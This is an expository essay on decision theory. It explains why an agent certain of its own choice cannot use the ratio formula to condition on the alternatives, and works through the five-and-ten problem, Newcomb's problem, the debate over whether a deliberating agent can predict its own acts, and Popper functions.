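# Conditioning on Actions an Agent Is Certain It Will Not Take

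## Why an agent that knows its choice cannot condition on the alternatives

The usual method in decision theory is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. Many theorists take these weights to be conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of an outcome given an act is ordinarily the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the act. An agent that is certain what it will do gives every other act probability zero, so it would have to divide by zero to calculate the expected utility of any of them.

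Philosophers, game theorists, statisticians and computer scientists have all run into this problem and devised quite different tools for it. The problem matters because an agent that handles the division by zero badly can settle on the worse of two options and never see evidence of its mistake.

### Conditional probability, EDT and CDT

Picture an agent's beliefs as a weight of 1 spread over possible worlds, each world being a complete way things might turn out. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. To condition on a statement A, the agent discards every world in which A is false, then multiplies the weights of the remaining worlds by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. This gives the ratio formula:

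P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is greater than 0.

The reason for the proviso is simple. If the surviving worlds weigh nothing in total, no factor will bring them up to 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose she assigns probability 0.4 to studying and passing, 0.1 to studying and failing, 0.2 to passing without studying and 0.3 to failing without studying. Her probability of passing is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if she studies and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if she doesn't. If passing is worth 100 to her and the effort of studying reduces her utility by 10, studying has expected utility 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, against 40 for not studying. The denominators are her probabilities for her own acts, 0.5 for studying and 0.5 for not studying. She is therefore a self-predicting agent, meaning one whose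 beliefs include probabilities for its own acts.

The student has just followed evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the act. Critics object that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to bring it about. They prefer causal decision theory (CDT), the rule to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains the difference using a hidden state of the world that influences both the act and the outcome. An agent following EDT weights each hidden state by its probability given the act, while an agent following CDT uses the state's unconditional probability, since the act cannot change the state.

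EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set her accuracy at 99%. The agent then expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on taking one box, and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 conditional on taking both, so EDT favours one box. CDT treats the contents as fixed by the time the agent chooses. If the opaque box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth p million dollars and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so CDT favours both. Neal (2026), in *When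 to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, says fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and sides with CDT.

The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Two agents who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives each agent 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. EDT conditions on an agent's own choice, which the twin's choice matches, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. CDT treats the twin's choice as causally independent, with some probability p of cooperation, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1.

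Both disputes are about which of two well-defined numbers should guide the choice. But if an agent is certain which act it will choose, one of the EDT numbers is undefined.

### The five-and-ten problem

The simplest illustration is the five-and-ten problem, which involves no predictor or twin. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it obviously should take the $10. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this problem in its survey of the obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about.

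Suppose the agent follows EDT and knows it will get the face value of whichever bill it takes. If it assigns probability 0.5 to taking the $10, the value of taking the $10 is 10 × 0.5/0.5 = 10. If it assigns probability 0.001, the value is still 10 × 0.001/0.001 = 10. But if it is certain it will take the $5, so that P(take 5) = 1, then the value of taking the $5 is 5 × 1/1 = 5, and the value of taking the $10 is 10 × 0/0, which is undefined.

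When P(A) is zero, the ratio formula gives P(B given A) as 0/0, which could equal any number. Multiplied out, the formula is P(A and B) = P(B given A) × P(A). Writing x for P(B given A), this becomes 0 = x × 0, which every x satisfies. The agent's probabilities are therefore compatible with the $10 bill being worth $10, being worth nothing, or triggering a disaster.

A working program needs a rule for values it cannot compute. Suppose it replaces them with 0. An agent certain that it will take the $5 then compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. If the same program starts with P(take 10) = 1, the value of the $10 is 10, the value of the $5 is undefined and becomes 0, and the agent takes the $10. In both cases the belief leads to the choice and the choice makes the belief true, so both are equilibria, and the probabilities do not favour the better one.

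How many equilibria there are depends on the number the programmer puts in:

| Value put in for an act of probability 0 | Agent starts certain of taking $5 | Agent starts certain of taking $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Takes $5, as it believed | Takes $10, as it believed |
| Between 5 and 10 | Takes $10, so the belief was false | Takes $10, as it believed |
| Above 10 | Takes $10, so the belief was false | Takes $5, so the belief was false |

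Only the good equilibrium survives in the middle row, but that is because the programmer picked a number between the two payoffs, and a programmer who can do that already knows which bill to take. With the numbers in the bottom row, the agent cannot consistently be certain of either choice.

The upper left cell contains what could be called a self-confirming error. The agent's low estimate of an act stops it from taking the act, so the estimate is never corrected. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the good equilibrium has the same defect, but there it is harmless. A person who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd beliefs about what it would mean if she took the $5 ("I'd have to be blind"). She still takes the better bill because those beliefs count against the $5, whereas the formal agent's absurd beliefs count against the $10.

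Writers disagree about how robust the error is, but mostly in wording. Demski and Garrabrant call it stable, meaning that more thinking does not help. They are mainly discussing agents that search for proofs about their own actions, which arrive at the $5 by a separate, purely logical route. Jessica Taylor, in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, calls the bad equilibrium extremely unstable, because once the agent gives taking the $10 any positive probability, its estimate becomes exactly right. The two claims are compatible, since reflection does not correct the error while that probability stays at zero, but in this simple problem any positive probability does.

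The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares write the EDT rule with the convention that the agent does not consider acts of probability 0. An agent certain of how many boxes it will take therefore takes that many, and its belief about itself is accurate. It never compares the expected payoffs of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with noticing in 1977 that extreme starting beliefs can make an EDT agent do anything, whatever else it knows.

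CDT handles this case more easily. Taylor notes that it always produces a defined value and takes the $10, although it has to evaluate the $5 in an imagined world where a physical law has failed. But whether the value is defined depends on how the agent stores its causal knowledge. The formula that Everitt and colleagues give for CDT still requires the probability of each outcome given the hidden state and the act. The agent can apply the formula if it stores this probability as a separate part of its causal model, but if it has to calculate the probability from its overall probabilities using the ratio formula, it must again divide by zero.

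### How an agent could become certain

A sensible agent could be completely certain of its act before performing it in at least three ways, some more convincing than others.

The purest case is an agent with self-knowledge and unlimited reasoning. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, an idealisation known as logical omniscience. What a deterministic program outputs on a given input is a matter of logic, like the sum of two numbers, so a logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code and input assigns probability 1 to the act the code produces. Soares and Fallenstein make the corresponding point about the agent's surroundings, that every act the agent does not take has probability zero in any sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world. To find out what it will do, such an agent must complete a calculation whose result depends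 on what it will do. Taylor observes that this calculation loops forever unless something selects a belief that agrees with the choice it produces, and the five-and-ten problem has two such beliefs.

An agent can also become certain of its choice in a much more ordinary way, by finishing its deliberation. It weighs its options, settles on the $5, adds "I will take the $5" to its beliefs, and then looks over the alternatives once more before it acts. Learning often reduces a probability to 0. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek 2003) gives the example of a person who starts with probability 1/2 that a die lands odd, learns that it did, and from then on gives probability 0 to its having landed even. Likewise, an agent that treats its decision as a known fact gives probability 0 to the acts it rejected. This causes trouble even for careful statements of the standard problems.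 Neal requires a participant in Newcomb's problem to judge the predictor equally accurate conditional on taking one box and conditional on taking both, and to keep judging so whatever she notices about the progress of her own thinking. If she notices that she has become certain of her choice, the ratio formula leaves one of those two conditional probabilities undefined.

An agent that observes itself for a long time can become nearly certain of what it will do, but usually not completely certain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict both their own actions and their perceptions, and revise these predictions from experience. If such an agent's initial hypotheses include the true description of itself and its surroundings, its predictions converge on the truth. An agent that always takes the $5 would therefore come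 to expect to take it. Whether the probability of taking the $10 ever reaches zero depends on how the agent learns. If it starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, then after seeing itself take the $5 a thousand times it gives the $10 a probability of 1/1,002. This is small but not zero, so the agent can still divide by it to condition on taking the $10. An agent that uses observed frequencies gives the $10 a probability of 0/1,000, which leaves the conditional probability undefined.

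Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, encounters a related circularity when defining EDT for a whole population. Each agent chooses an act by consulting a model of how people fare given each act, but how they fare depends on what they choose. He answers that the model exists first and causes the act, after which reality may turn out to match the model. This removes the appearance of paradox but does not supply a value for an act nobody performs. Sjölander proves that if everyone's model is correct, EDT leads everyone to the same act. In a population consisting only of such agents, the average outcome given the other act would be 0/0, so there would be no fact for a model to match.

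### Probability zero is not impossibility

An agent may be able to perform an act that has probability zero, so the act may still need a value. Hájek collects several reasons not to infer, in general, that an event with probability zero is impossible. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, although the probability of this is zero. Every other endless sequence of heads and tails also has probability zero, and one of these sequences would have to occur.

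The distinction matters in decision theory because an agent's options depend on what it can do, regardless of what it expects to do. A zero-probability act is one the agent can perform but assigns probability 0. The $10 bill is within reach, the agent's arm works, and the agent would have taken the bill if the comparison had rated the $10 higher. This view is somewhat harder to maintain when the agent knows its own code, because "the agent takes the $10" then contradicts a truth of logic. Still, the code outputs "take the $5" only because one of its steps compared the two bills and rated the $10 lower. The fact that the agent was never going to take the $10 can't justify that rating, because that fact is a result of the rating.

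Hájek also points out that someone who has learned that the die landed odd can surely still say that the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is 1. The ratio formula has no value there. He concludes that the formula constrains conditional probability wherever the denominator is positive, and that treating it as the definition was a mistake. If so, repair is possible, because an agent may have conditional probabilities that the formula does not supply. Those probabilities have to come from another source.

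### Four tests for a repair

For an agent that predicts itself, a source of such values should meet four requirements.

1. It gives a value for every available act, including the zero-probability ones.
2. It agrees with the ratio formula wherever the act has positive probability.
3. It rules out the self-confirming error, so that the agent cannot settle on the $5 because of a low estimate that its own choice protects from correction.
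4. It does not rest on an arbitrary choice, such as a number the programmer happened to type in.

Assigning a fixed number to every undefined value passes the first two tests, but it fails the third if the number is low and the fourth if the number is well chosen. Ignoring zero-probability acts fails the first and third tests.

The fourth test is harder to meet than it looks, because a procedure can be systematic and still depend on an arbitrary choice. Hájek asks for the probability that a random point on the globe lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator. The equator has no area, so the ratio is 0/0, but one half seems clearly right, and we can recover it by taking a band of even width around the equator and shrinking it. A band that stays wider in the west than in the east as it shrinks gives an answer above one half, so someone has to decide which bands are the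 proper ones.

Giving every action a nonzero probability does not solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost certainly takes a bad option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Every conditional probability is now defined. Suppose this agent must choose between the $5 and $10 bills, and repairing the damage would cost $100. If it takes the $10, it must have been hit, so it values that action at 10 − 100 = −90. It therefore takes the $5, even though it has applied the ratio formula correctly. Conditioning on the action brings in whatever would explain it, but the agent needed to know only what the action would cause.

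Everitt and colleagues get past the first test most directly, by requiring the agent's model to give every action positive probability in every situation it treats as possible. Otherwise, they argue, the agent could not deliberate about the action. They also assume that the agent's actual policy is deterministic, and accept that the agent's model of itself will therefore disagree with how it behaves.

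## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own acts

Everitt and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by making the probability of every action positive. Some philosophers instead hold that an agent still deciding what to do should assign no probabilities to the acts it is choosing between, in which case none of those acts can have probability zero. Isaac Levi summarized this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn had defended a version of it in 1977, when he wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things one can bring about as one pleases. In *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, Gilboa (1993) similarly concludes from the prisoner's dilemma between identical players that formal models of choice must not assume that agents know their own choices.

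Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a strong thesis and a weak one. The strong thesis is that an agent assigns no probabilities to its options while it deliberates. The weak thesis is that it must regard every option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing it fully believes rules the option out. Wlodek Rabinowicz, the critic Levi is answering, had stated the weak thesis as a ban on giving any option probability 0 or 1. Levi's version is more permissive because he thinks an option can have probability 0 and still be a serious possibility. An agent could therefore satisfy Levi's weak thesis and still give some acts probability 0, in which case conditioning on those acts with the ratio formula would mean dividing by zero. Only the strong thesis or Rabinowicz's ban rules this out.

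### The argument from betting

The main argument starts from an old way of measuring belief. If a person will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.7. Now suppose she is choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and someone offers her, for 95 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if she takes the $10. Taking the $10 leaves her with $10.05 if she buys the ticket and $10 if she doesn't. Taking the $5 leaves her with $4.05 if she buys the ticket and $5 if she doesn't. So she buys the ticket and takes the $10, and she would do the same at any price below a dollar, no matter how unlikely she had thought she was to take the $10.

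Levi infers that an agent choosing between $5 and $10 has a betting rate of 1 on taking the $10. Spohn infers from similar cases that she has no betting rate for her own acts, since only the net gain matters to her. If a $50 ticket paid $100 for taking the $5, she would buy it and take the $5, which would show what she prefers but not what she expected to do. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) write out the payoffs for the general case, none of which includes the agent's probability for her own act.

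The rest of Levi's argument runs as follows.

1. An agent's probabilities are the rates at which it would bet.
2. An agent choosing between a better and a worse option will pay up to the full stake for a bet that it takes the better one.
3. So if it has a probability for taking the better option, that probability is 1, and it fully believes that it will take that option.
4. An option that the agent fully believes it will not take is not available to it.
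5. So only the better option is available, and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

He finds this conclusion coherent but useless, because a theory of choice should sometimes rule something out. He avoids it by denying that a deliberating agent has probabilities for its options.

Critics have attacked nearly every step of Levi's argument. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the identification of probabilities with betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. Rabinowicz likewise holds that when a bet affects the event it is about, the agent may still have a probability for that event, but its willingness to bet no longer reveals that probability. The decision theorist James Joyce, whom Liu and Price quote at length,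 says that the probabilities of acts are likewise hard to measure but that this doesn't make them incoherent. Levi accepts that his argument depends on identifying probabilities with betting rates. He says an agent could have some other kind of probability for its acts, but it would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

Rabinowicz also doubts that the agent would pay the full stake, because someone unsure of taking the $10 would be foolish to pay a dollar for a ticket that pays at most a dollar. Levi replies that the agent chooses the ticket and the act as a package, and that an agent unsure of carrying out a package does not have it as an option. This reply works if choosing and acting happen at once. An agent that buys the ticket a minute before it tries to take the $10 has some reason to be as cautious as Rabinowicz suggests.

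The most important objection for the five-and-ten problem concerns availability. Hájek points out that a diner who is certain of ordering the red wine is still able to order the white. If "available" means "within the agent's power", an option remains available even when the agent is certain it will not take it. If the word means "compatible with what the agent believes", the diner can still use the principles of choice after deciding, to confirm that the red was better. The diner can also use them when no option is ruled out, as when two wines are equally good and the diner tosses a coin.

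In another version of the argument, Levi assumes that the agent is certain it will choose rationally. Hájek answers that a rational agent may well doubt its own rationality. And even an agent with no such doubts may not yet know which option is rational, since the purpose of deliberation is to work that out.

### Whether act probabilities have a use

Spohn has a simpler argument that does not depend on bets. A decision maker considers what each act would lead to and how much she would like that outcome. She picks the act she likes best, however probable it is, so a model of her decision need not include that probability.

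The obvious counterexample is EDT as Richard Jeffrey presented it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey assigns probabilities to acts just as he does to the weather, and evaluates acts with the ratio formula. On his account, choosing an act makes it true that one performs it, and so raises its probability to 1. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.1 to taking the $10 and 0.9 to taking the $5. Its overall expectation is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Choosing the $10 would raise this to 10 and choosing the $5 would lower it to 5, so the agent chooses the $10. The probability of taking the $5 falls to 0 only when the agent chooses, after it has finished comparing the acts. Jeffrey's account therefore works for an agent that starts undecided, but not for one that starts out certain of what it will do.

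Joyce agrees with Spohn that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy, and that an act's probability should play no part in calculating its expected utility. EDT meets this condition as long as the act's probability is positive. An agent caught in the self-confirming error violates it by rating the $10 low because it is certain not to take it, and so in effect commits the fallacy Joyce describes.

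Joyce nevertheless thinks a deliberating agent needs probabilities for its acts in order to understand how its decisions cause them. He holds that these beliefs relate to evidence in an unusual way, since an agent's belief that it will decide on an act can make itself true. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he uses this to reply to Jeffrey that a deliberating agent can create evidence about its act that outweighs whatever it knew beforehand. The agent may therefore ignore its own track record, and need not expect to take the $5 again even if it has taken it a thousand times.

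Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi are mostly disagreeing about words. Joyce counts the intention an agent is forming as a kind of belief, and Levi does not, but both hold that a deliberating agent is not bound by its past record. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting an act and deciding on it with the example of a volunteer with a brain chip that controls her behaviour. Scientists tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She predicts the walk from what they tell her, whereas a person who decides to take a walk expects it because of her reasons for going.

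Liu and Price are probably right about much of the dispute, but the strong thesis has problems that a change of vocabulary would not remove. Hájek observes that if an agent believes its twin will choose as it does, a probability for the twin's choice would fix one for its own. Under the strong thesis, the agent must therefore have no probability for the twin's choice either. The agent would also lose these probabilities when it began deliberating and regain them when it finished, although it had received no evidence at either moment.

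### Deliberation as gradual revision

In a 1990 book, Brian Skyrms made act probabilities central to choosing. His agent begins undecided, with some probability for each act. It calculates each act's expected utility, raises the probability of any act whose expected utility is above the agent's current overall expectation, and repeats. Frank Arntzenius built a decision theory on this idea in 2008, and Joyce describes deliberation in a similar way. Joyce's agent ordinarily stops when it has become certain of its decision, while in Skyrms's version, as Hájek reports it, the probability of the chosen act ends up at "virtually 1".

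One simple rule for the revision is to multiply each act's probability by its value and divide by the overall expectation. If the agent starts with probability 0.1 for the $10, the new probability is 0.1 × 10/5.5 = 0.182. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Step | P(take 5) | P(take 10) | Overall expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.182 | 5.91 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.308 | 6.54 |
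| 3 | 0.529 | 0.471 | 7.35 |
| 4 | 0.360 | 0.640 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 0.220 | 0.780 | 8.90 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 9.96 |

Each step doubles the odds in favour of the $10, because it is worth twice as much as the $5. The probability of taking the $5 approaches 0 but never reaches it, so at every step the agent can still divide by it and find that the $5 is worth $5. An agent that began with a one-in-a-million probability of taking the $10 would favour it after about twenty steps.

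If an agent starts with a probability of exactly zero for taking the $10, multiplication can never raise it, since zero times anything is zero. A different rule takes a tenth of the amount by which each act's value exceeds the overall expectation, adds it to that act's probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the agent is certain of taking the $5 but values the $10 at 10, the excess is 5, and the probability of taking the $10 rises from 0 to 0.5/1.5, or one third. This rule can raise the probability above zero for a CDT agent whose causal model includes a value for the $10. An EDT agent that relies on the ratio formula has no such value to put into the rule, so its probability stays at zero.

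The process also matters more for CDT than for EDT. Suppose that at each step the agent revises only the probabilities of its acts, not the probabilities of outcomes given each act. Then its EDT values never change, so EDT always picks the act that looked best at the start. But its CDT values may change, because its beliefs about hidden states shift along with its beliefs about its acts.

For example, suppose a perfect predictor has put $10 in whichever of two boxes she expects the agent to leave. If the agent gives probability 0.8 to taking the left box, it gives the same probability to the money being in the right one. According to CDT, the right box is then worth $8 and the left $2. One step of the multiplying rule brings both acts to probability 0.5, where both boxes are worth $5 and revision stops. Arntzenius calls this kind of stopping point a "mixed decision".

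Gradual revision does not correct conditional values that were misleading from the start. In the cosmic ray example, the agent thinks it would take the $10 only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits, so it values that act at −90. It has no reason to raise the act's probability, however long it deliberates.

### What the thesis achieves if it is true

If the strong thesis is right and taking the $10 has no probability, P(A and B)/P(A) has no value, just as it has none when P(A) is 0. Levi accepts this, and favours theories that start from the probabilities of consequences given each act, without probabilities for the acts themselves. According to Liu and Price, Frank Ramsey took the same view in 1929. An agent with such conditional probabilities could evaluate the $10, but it could do so equally well while certain of taking the $5. The thesis therefore contributes little to the solution,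 which depends on conditional probabilities that do not come from the ratio formula. Rabinowicz's ban on 0 and 1 would let the agent keep the formula, but does not explain how an agent that has become certain could comply.

An agent that can compute its act from its code is a harder case. If it is logically omniscient, it is certain of its act before it begins. Hájek remarks, about ideally rational agents in general, that one that sees at once which options are acceptable does not deliberate. A defender of the thesis can therefore say that the thesis doesn't apply to this agent. But the program must still output an act, and if it does so by comparing two values, it needs both of them even if the comparison doesn't count as deliberation.

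A program with limited computing power may remain uncertain about what it will do until its calculation ends. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that a free agent's act may sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent uses no randomness. For example, a program that always takes whichever bill it predicted it would not take can never predict its act correctly. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has the opposite difficulty, because it can make either prediction come true.

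Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares such cases to the paradoxes of truth. Adam may take one box containing $10 or two containing $20 in total, and a trustworthy stranger promises him $100 more if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box to earn the bonus would be rational, so it would not earn the bonus. This resembles the liar's sentence "this sentence is false". If the stranger instead rewards a rational choice, Adam takes both boxes and gets the bonus. Like the sentence "this sentence is true", this case leads to no contradiction, but the bonus still cannot be a reason for him. If he paid $11 to have the second box opened, he would be acting irrationally and would lose the bonus. Gaifman concludes that an agent must leave such self-referring conditions out of its deliberation, and derives rules like those of Levi and Spohn from this principle.

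A programmer could follow this advice by separating the part of the program that predicts its acts from the part that compares them. Liu and Price describe a similar case, in which a person's phone assistant uses his dining and shopping history to estimate what he will do. Together, the person and the phone have probabilities for his acts, but he does not use them to choose. The separation prevents the program from rating the $10 badly merely because it predicts taking the $5. The comparing part still needs its own estimate of what would happen if the program took the $10.

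An agent that re-evaluates a decision has already finished deliberating, so even the strong thesis allows it to be certain of its choice. If re-evaluating counts as deliberating again, the agent has to give up that certainty, and it can't do so by conditioning, which never lowers a probability of 1. It could go back to a saved copy of its earlier beliefs and add everything it has learned since, except the decision. But some of what it has learned may be a result of the decision. If it has seen its own hand moving towards the $5, adding that observation could make it nearly certain again that it will take the $5.

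## Conditional probability as the basic notion: Popper functions

An agent that cannot calculate a conditional probability by division can store it instead. A Popper function is a two-place probability function that takes the probability of one statement given another as basic, treats ordinary probabilities as a special case, and allows conditions of probability 0. It can assign a probability to "I receive $10" given "I take the $10" even when the agent is certain that it will take the $5.

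### Where the idea came from

Popper functions are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, but others had the idea earlier. In *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, Makinson (2011) traces it to an attempt by Mazurkiewicz in 1932 and credits Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum with the first really successful system, in 1940. Popper published his own axioms in the 1950s. Easwaran explains in *Conditional Probabilities* that Popper derives the logic of "and" and "not" from the probabilities, rather than assuming that the words have their usual meanings.

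Alfréd Rényi had a more practical purpose. Statisticians sometimes want to treat every number on an infinite line as equally likely. The total probability could not then equal 1, but it still makes sense to ask how probable it is that a number lies in a short stretch given that it lies in a longer finite one. Easwaran points out that Rényi's later books add an axiom that excludes the zero-probability conditions Popper cared about. Bruno de Finetti held that every judgement of probability depends on what the person knows at the time. The theory that grew out of his work and Lester Dubins's in the 1970s can supply probabilities given any condition that is not contradictory.

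Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, wanted to allow conditions of probability 0 for a reason closer to the five-and-ten problem. He justifies the ratio formula with conditional bets, which are off unless the condition comes true. If you know the condition is false, you know the bet is off, so nothing settles what odds would be reasonable. Yet someone who knows that Kennedy was assassinated can still think Kennedy would very probably have won the 1964 election had he not been killed. Stalnaker concludes that the lack of odds reflects a fact about bets rather than about beliefs, and he extends the theory to cover what he calls counterfactual probabilities.

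### The axioms

Bas van Fraassen gave the axioms their simplest form in 1976. In Makinson's version there are three.

1. If A and A′ are logically equivalent, then P(B given A) = P(B given A′). How someone words the condition makes no difference.
2. For each A, the probabilities given A either obey the ordinary rules of probability or are all equal to 1. In both cases P(A given A) = 1.
3. P(B and C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). For example, the probability that a student studies and passes is the probability that she studies, multiplied by the probability that she passes given that she studies.

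Van Fraassen calls a condition normal if the probabilities given it obey the ordinary rules, and abnormal if they all equal 1. An abnormal condition is useless for planning because, given that condition, every outcome and its negation both have probability 1. Contradictions are always abnormal. An abnormal condition has probability 0 given any normal one.

The systems differ over which other statements may be abnormal. Van Fraassen's three axioms leave this almost entirely open. Popper's system adds that every statement with positive probability is normal. Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's goes further and makes every consistent statement normal. Makinson quotes Hugues Leblanc, who defends the weaker requirement on the grounds that some consistent statements may be so unbelievable that anyone who came to believe them would believe anything.

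The unconditional probability of B is its probability given a tautology, such as "it is raining or it isn't". With a tautology as the condition, the third axiom becomes P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Dividing by P(A) gives the ratio formula when P(A) is positive, but when P(A) is 0, this equation does not restrict P(B given A).

### Hájek's case against the ratio formula

Many textbooks present the ratio formula as the definition of conditional probability. Under that definition, a number stored for a zero-probability act would not be a conditional probability, even if it were called one. Hájek answers that people had the concept of conditional probability long before mathematicians wrote the formula, so the formula is an analysis of that concept and could be wrong.

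One of Hájek's examples concerns a coin you believe to be fair. The probability that it lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2. But you have no idea who Joe is or whether he ever tosses coins, and Hájek thinks you may reasonably have no probability that he will toss this one. The ratio formula then can't give the answer of 1/2, because the probabilities it divides don't exist. Someone might object that we can know a ratio without knowing its terms, as when two children balance on a seesaw and must weigh the same. Hájek answers that the children do have weights, whereas you have no probability for Joe's toss.

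A more careful reply would consider every probability you might have given to the toss and note that the ratio is always 1/2. Hájek objects that this replaces the original formula with a more complicated one. It also needs a rule for which probabilities to consider, and he thinks any such rule already relies on conditional judgements.

He finds the same pattern in physics. Quantum mechanics can give a probability of 1/2 that a particle will be measured as spin-up, given that a physicist measures its spin in a certain direction, but it gives no probability that the physicist will make the measurement.

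Easwaran is only partly persuaded. He suggests that free acts may be part of the background that probabilities depend on, like the setup of an experiment, rather than conditions in the usual sense. An agent would then have a separate probability function for each act, much as in the theories Levi favours, and would still need a function for taking the $10.

Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the fundamental notion. His argument allows a conditional probability to have a value even when the act conditioned on has probability zero. The right value is obvious in his examples and in the five-and-ten problem, but the axioms do not determine it.

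### Two Popper functions for the five-and-ten problem

Suppose there are three possible worlds. In the first, the agent takes the $5 and receives $5. In the second, it takes the $10 and receives $10. In the third, it takes the $10 but receives nothing, because the bill is a forgery. The agent is certain that it will take the $5.

Two Popper functions, H and L, can share this certainty and disagree about the $10. Both assign probability 1 to the world where the agent takes the $5, given any condition compatible with that world. If a condition rules that world out, the remaining worlds share the probability, with odds of 9 to 1 for the genuine bill under H and 9 to 1 for the forgery under L.

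| World | Unconditional (H and L) | Given "takes $10" (H) | Given "takes $10" (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes $5, receives $5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes $10, receives $10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Takes $10, receives nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected payoff | $5 | $9 | $1 |

Both functions satisfy all the axioms, since 0 × 0.9 and 0 × 0.1 are both 0, as the third axiom requires. Easwaran reports John Kemeny's general result from 1955 that, with finitely many basic statements, every Popper function comes from an ordered list of ordinary probability functions. Conditioning on a statement uses the first function on the list that gives that statement positive probability.

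An agent with function H compares $5 with $9 and takes the $10, so it was wrong to be certain that it would take the $5. An agent with function L compares $5 with $1 and takes the $5, as it expected, so it never discovers that the $10 bill was genuine. This is the self-confirming error again, even though all the agent's conditional probabilities are defined and its beliefs break no rule.

The agent can't avoid function L just by being certain that each bill pays its face value, because the unconditional probability of a forgery is already 0 under L. Since the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, it is also certain that either it won't take the $10 or it will receive $10, and that either it won't take the $10 or it will receive nothing. Neither of these certainties determines what the agent expects given that it does take the $10.

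A programmer can force the right answer by making the forgery world abnormal. That world then has probability 0 given "takes $10", so the bill is genuine with probability 1 and taking it is worth $10. Makinson shows that any Popper function can be read as one on which every consistent statement is normal, if we strengthen the background logic until the abnormal statements count as contradictions. The programmer would in effect be making "bills pay their face value" a law of logic, while leaving "I will take the $5" as an ordinary belief that the agent can suspend. That is sensible, but the axioms also let the programmer make the genuine-bill world abnormal instead, and then taking the $10 would be worth nothing.

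The programmer has less freedom when the agent knows its own code. If the code outputs "take the $5" and the background logic can prove this, then "I run this code and take the $10" is a contradiction and therefore abnormal. "I take the $10" may still be normal, but conditional on it, the agent must be certain that it does not run the code it thought it ran. It then has the same problem as the agent in the cosmic ray example. If the agent's knowledge of its code is also built into the logic, taking the $10 is itself abnormal and has no usable value.

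### What happens when the agent learns its own decision

The agents with functions H and L were certain from the start, but a Popper function may not help an agent that becomes certain by reaching a decision.

After an agent learns E, the usual rule sets its new probability of B given A equal to its old probability of B given both A and E. Suppose E is "I take the $5" and the agent now evaluates taking the $10. The rule then uses the agent's old probabilities given that it takes both bills. If it can take only one, this condition is a contradiction, so every outcome has probability 1. Adding up the payoffs in the three worlds would value the $10 at 5 + 10 + 0 = $15. This total depends on which worlds the model includes, so adding a world in which the agent loses $1,000 would change it to −$985.

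Easwaran points out that, in general, Popper functions combined with this rule cannot represent a person who learns something and later learns its opposite. Makinson notes that every consistent condition may be normal for an agent at first, and that updating alone can change this. He suggests that the usual rule is wrong for functions meant to represent how an agent responds to information that contradicts its beliefs, but he knows of no single correct replacement, because there are many ways to revise a set of beliefs.

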